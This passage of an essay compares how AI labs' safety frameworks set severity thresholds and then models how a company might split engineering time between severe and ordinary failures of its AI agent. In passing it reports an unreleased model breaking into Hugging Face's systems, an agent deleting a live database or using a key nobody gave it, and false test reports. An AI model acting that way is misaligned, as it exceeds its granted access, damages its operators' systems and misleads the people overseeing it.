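OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a specific severe threat. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of the criteria depends on how often the harm has happened, and according to a footnote, the company may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

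The legal thresholds are lower. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI considers probability when deciding whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar order. Google first identifies the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and later considers how often related events have occurred when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly make a global catastrophe much more likely, with no way to reverse the damage. The policy gives no figure for deaths or financial losses.

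OpenAI applied its threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It based this on tests and expert assessments of what the model could do, not on a count of attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

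The pause may have been partly a response to a real incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters, however, that its new measures were not simply a reaction to that incident. Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the framework's definition of severe harm may change.

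These documents support using severity to decide which failures get special treatment and probability to decide how much treatment is enough. They don't support any particular floor for an ordinary company, because their thresholds apply to the harm a model could do to society, and even the lowest is 1,000 times the imaginary company's $1,000,000.

### Far-fetched scenarios

A severe queue gives engineers who want a project approved a reason to exaggerate its importance. They can do this for almost any tool by imagining enough bad luck for it to play a part in a disaster. If the company's engineers have 200 hours a month and spend 20 hours on each of 100 such scenarios, they will do nothing else for ten months.

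The company can keep the queue short by requiring a demonstrated path to each harm. OpenAI's first criterion requires only an identifiable causal route to the harm, but a company that controls its own systems can require more because it can test each step with harmless commands. For the deleted database, an engineer would find a key in a file the agent can read, use it to read one row of the live database, and confirm that the key also has permission to delete. The engineer wouldn't have to show that the agent is likely to follow this path.

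It also helps to group scenarios by the restriction that would prevent them. A single change to the agent's permissions may prevent thirty different scenarios that end with it deleting the live database.

The requirement will exclude some real dangers, since nobody can demonstrate a prompt injection until someone has found wording that works. The company could keep undemonstrated scenarios on a separate list and test them again whenever the model, tools or permissions change. Clinton's agent shows why the company should retest even when only the model has changed.

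OpenAI uses a stricter standard, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is reasonable when the harm is many deaths. A company that applied this standard to every tool would never finish assessing them, because it can hardly ever rule out that an agent will do something strange. It could reserve the standard for losses that would put it out of business.

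### Keeping time for ordinary repairs

Users see badly formatted files every day and may never encounter a deleted database. If developers always fix severe failures first and there are always more of them to fix, they will never spend the ten hours it takes to fix the formatting.

Fixed shares of the engineers' time would prevent this. Suppose the company gives half of its 200 hours a month to the ordinary queue, 40% to the severe queue and 10% to searching for new failures. In the first month, the engineers use the 80 hours for severe failures to make the permission change. They use 80 of the 100 hours for ordinary failures to fix misdirected emails, wrong formats and false test reports, and the other 20 to start on unfinished tasks. By the end of the month, the company has removed $751,000 of its $970,000 in known monthly losses, or 77%. The engineers can spend the next month's hours for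 severe failures on credential theft.

The shares should apply to the whole month, not to each day. If the engineers worked on both queues in parallel, the permission change would take all month. If they all worked on that change first, they would finish it in 80 of their 200 hours, before the middle of the month, and still have time that month for the three ordinary repairs.

Fixed shares can't determine how much an annoyed user costs. If wrong formats drive away as many customers as in the earlier example, they cost $140,000 a month instead of $40,000. The ten-hour repair would then save $12,600 per hour of work, more than twice as much as the permission change, and the engineers should do it on the first day.

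The 20 hours of searching are the easiest to cut, because they may produce nothing in most months. But they are the only hours in which anyone would look for the misdirected emails, or check successful traces for signs that the agent used a key nobody gave it. If several months of searching turn up nothing, the team should probably change where it looks before cutting the hours.
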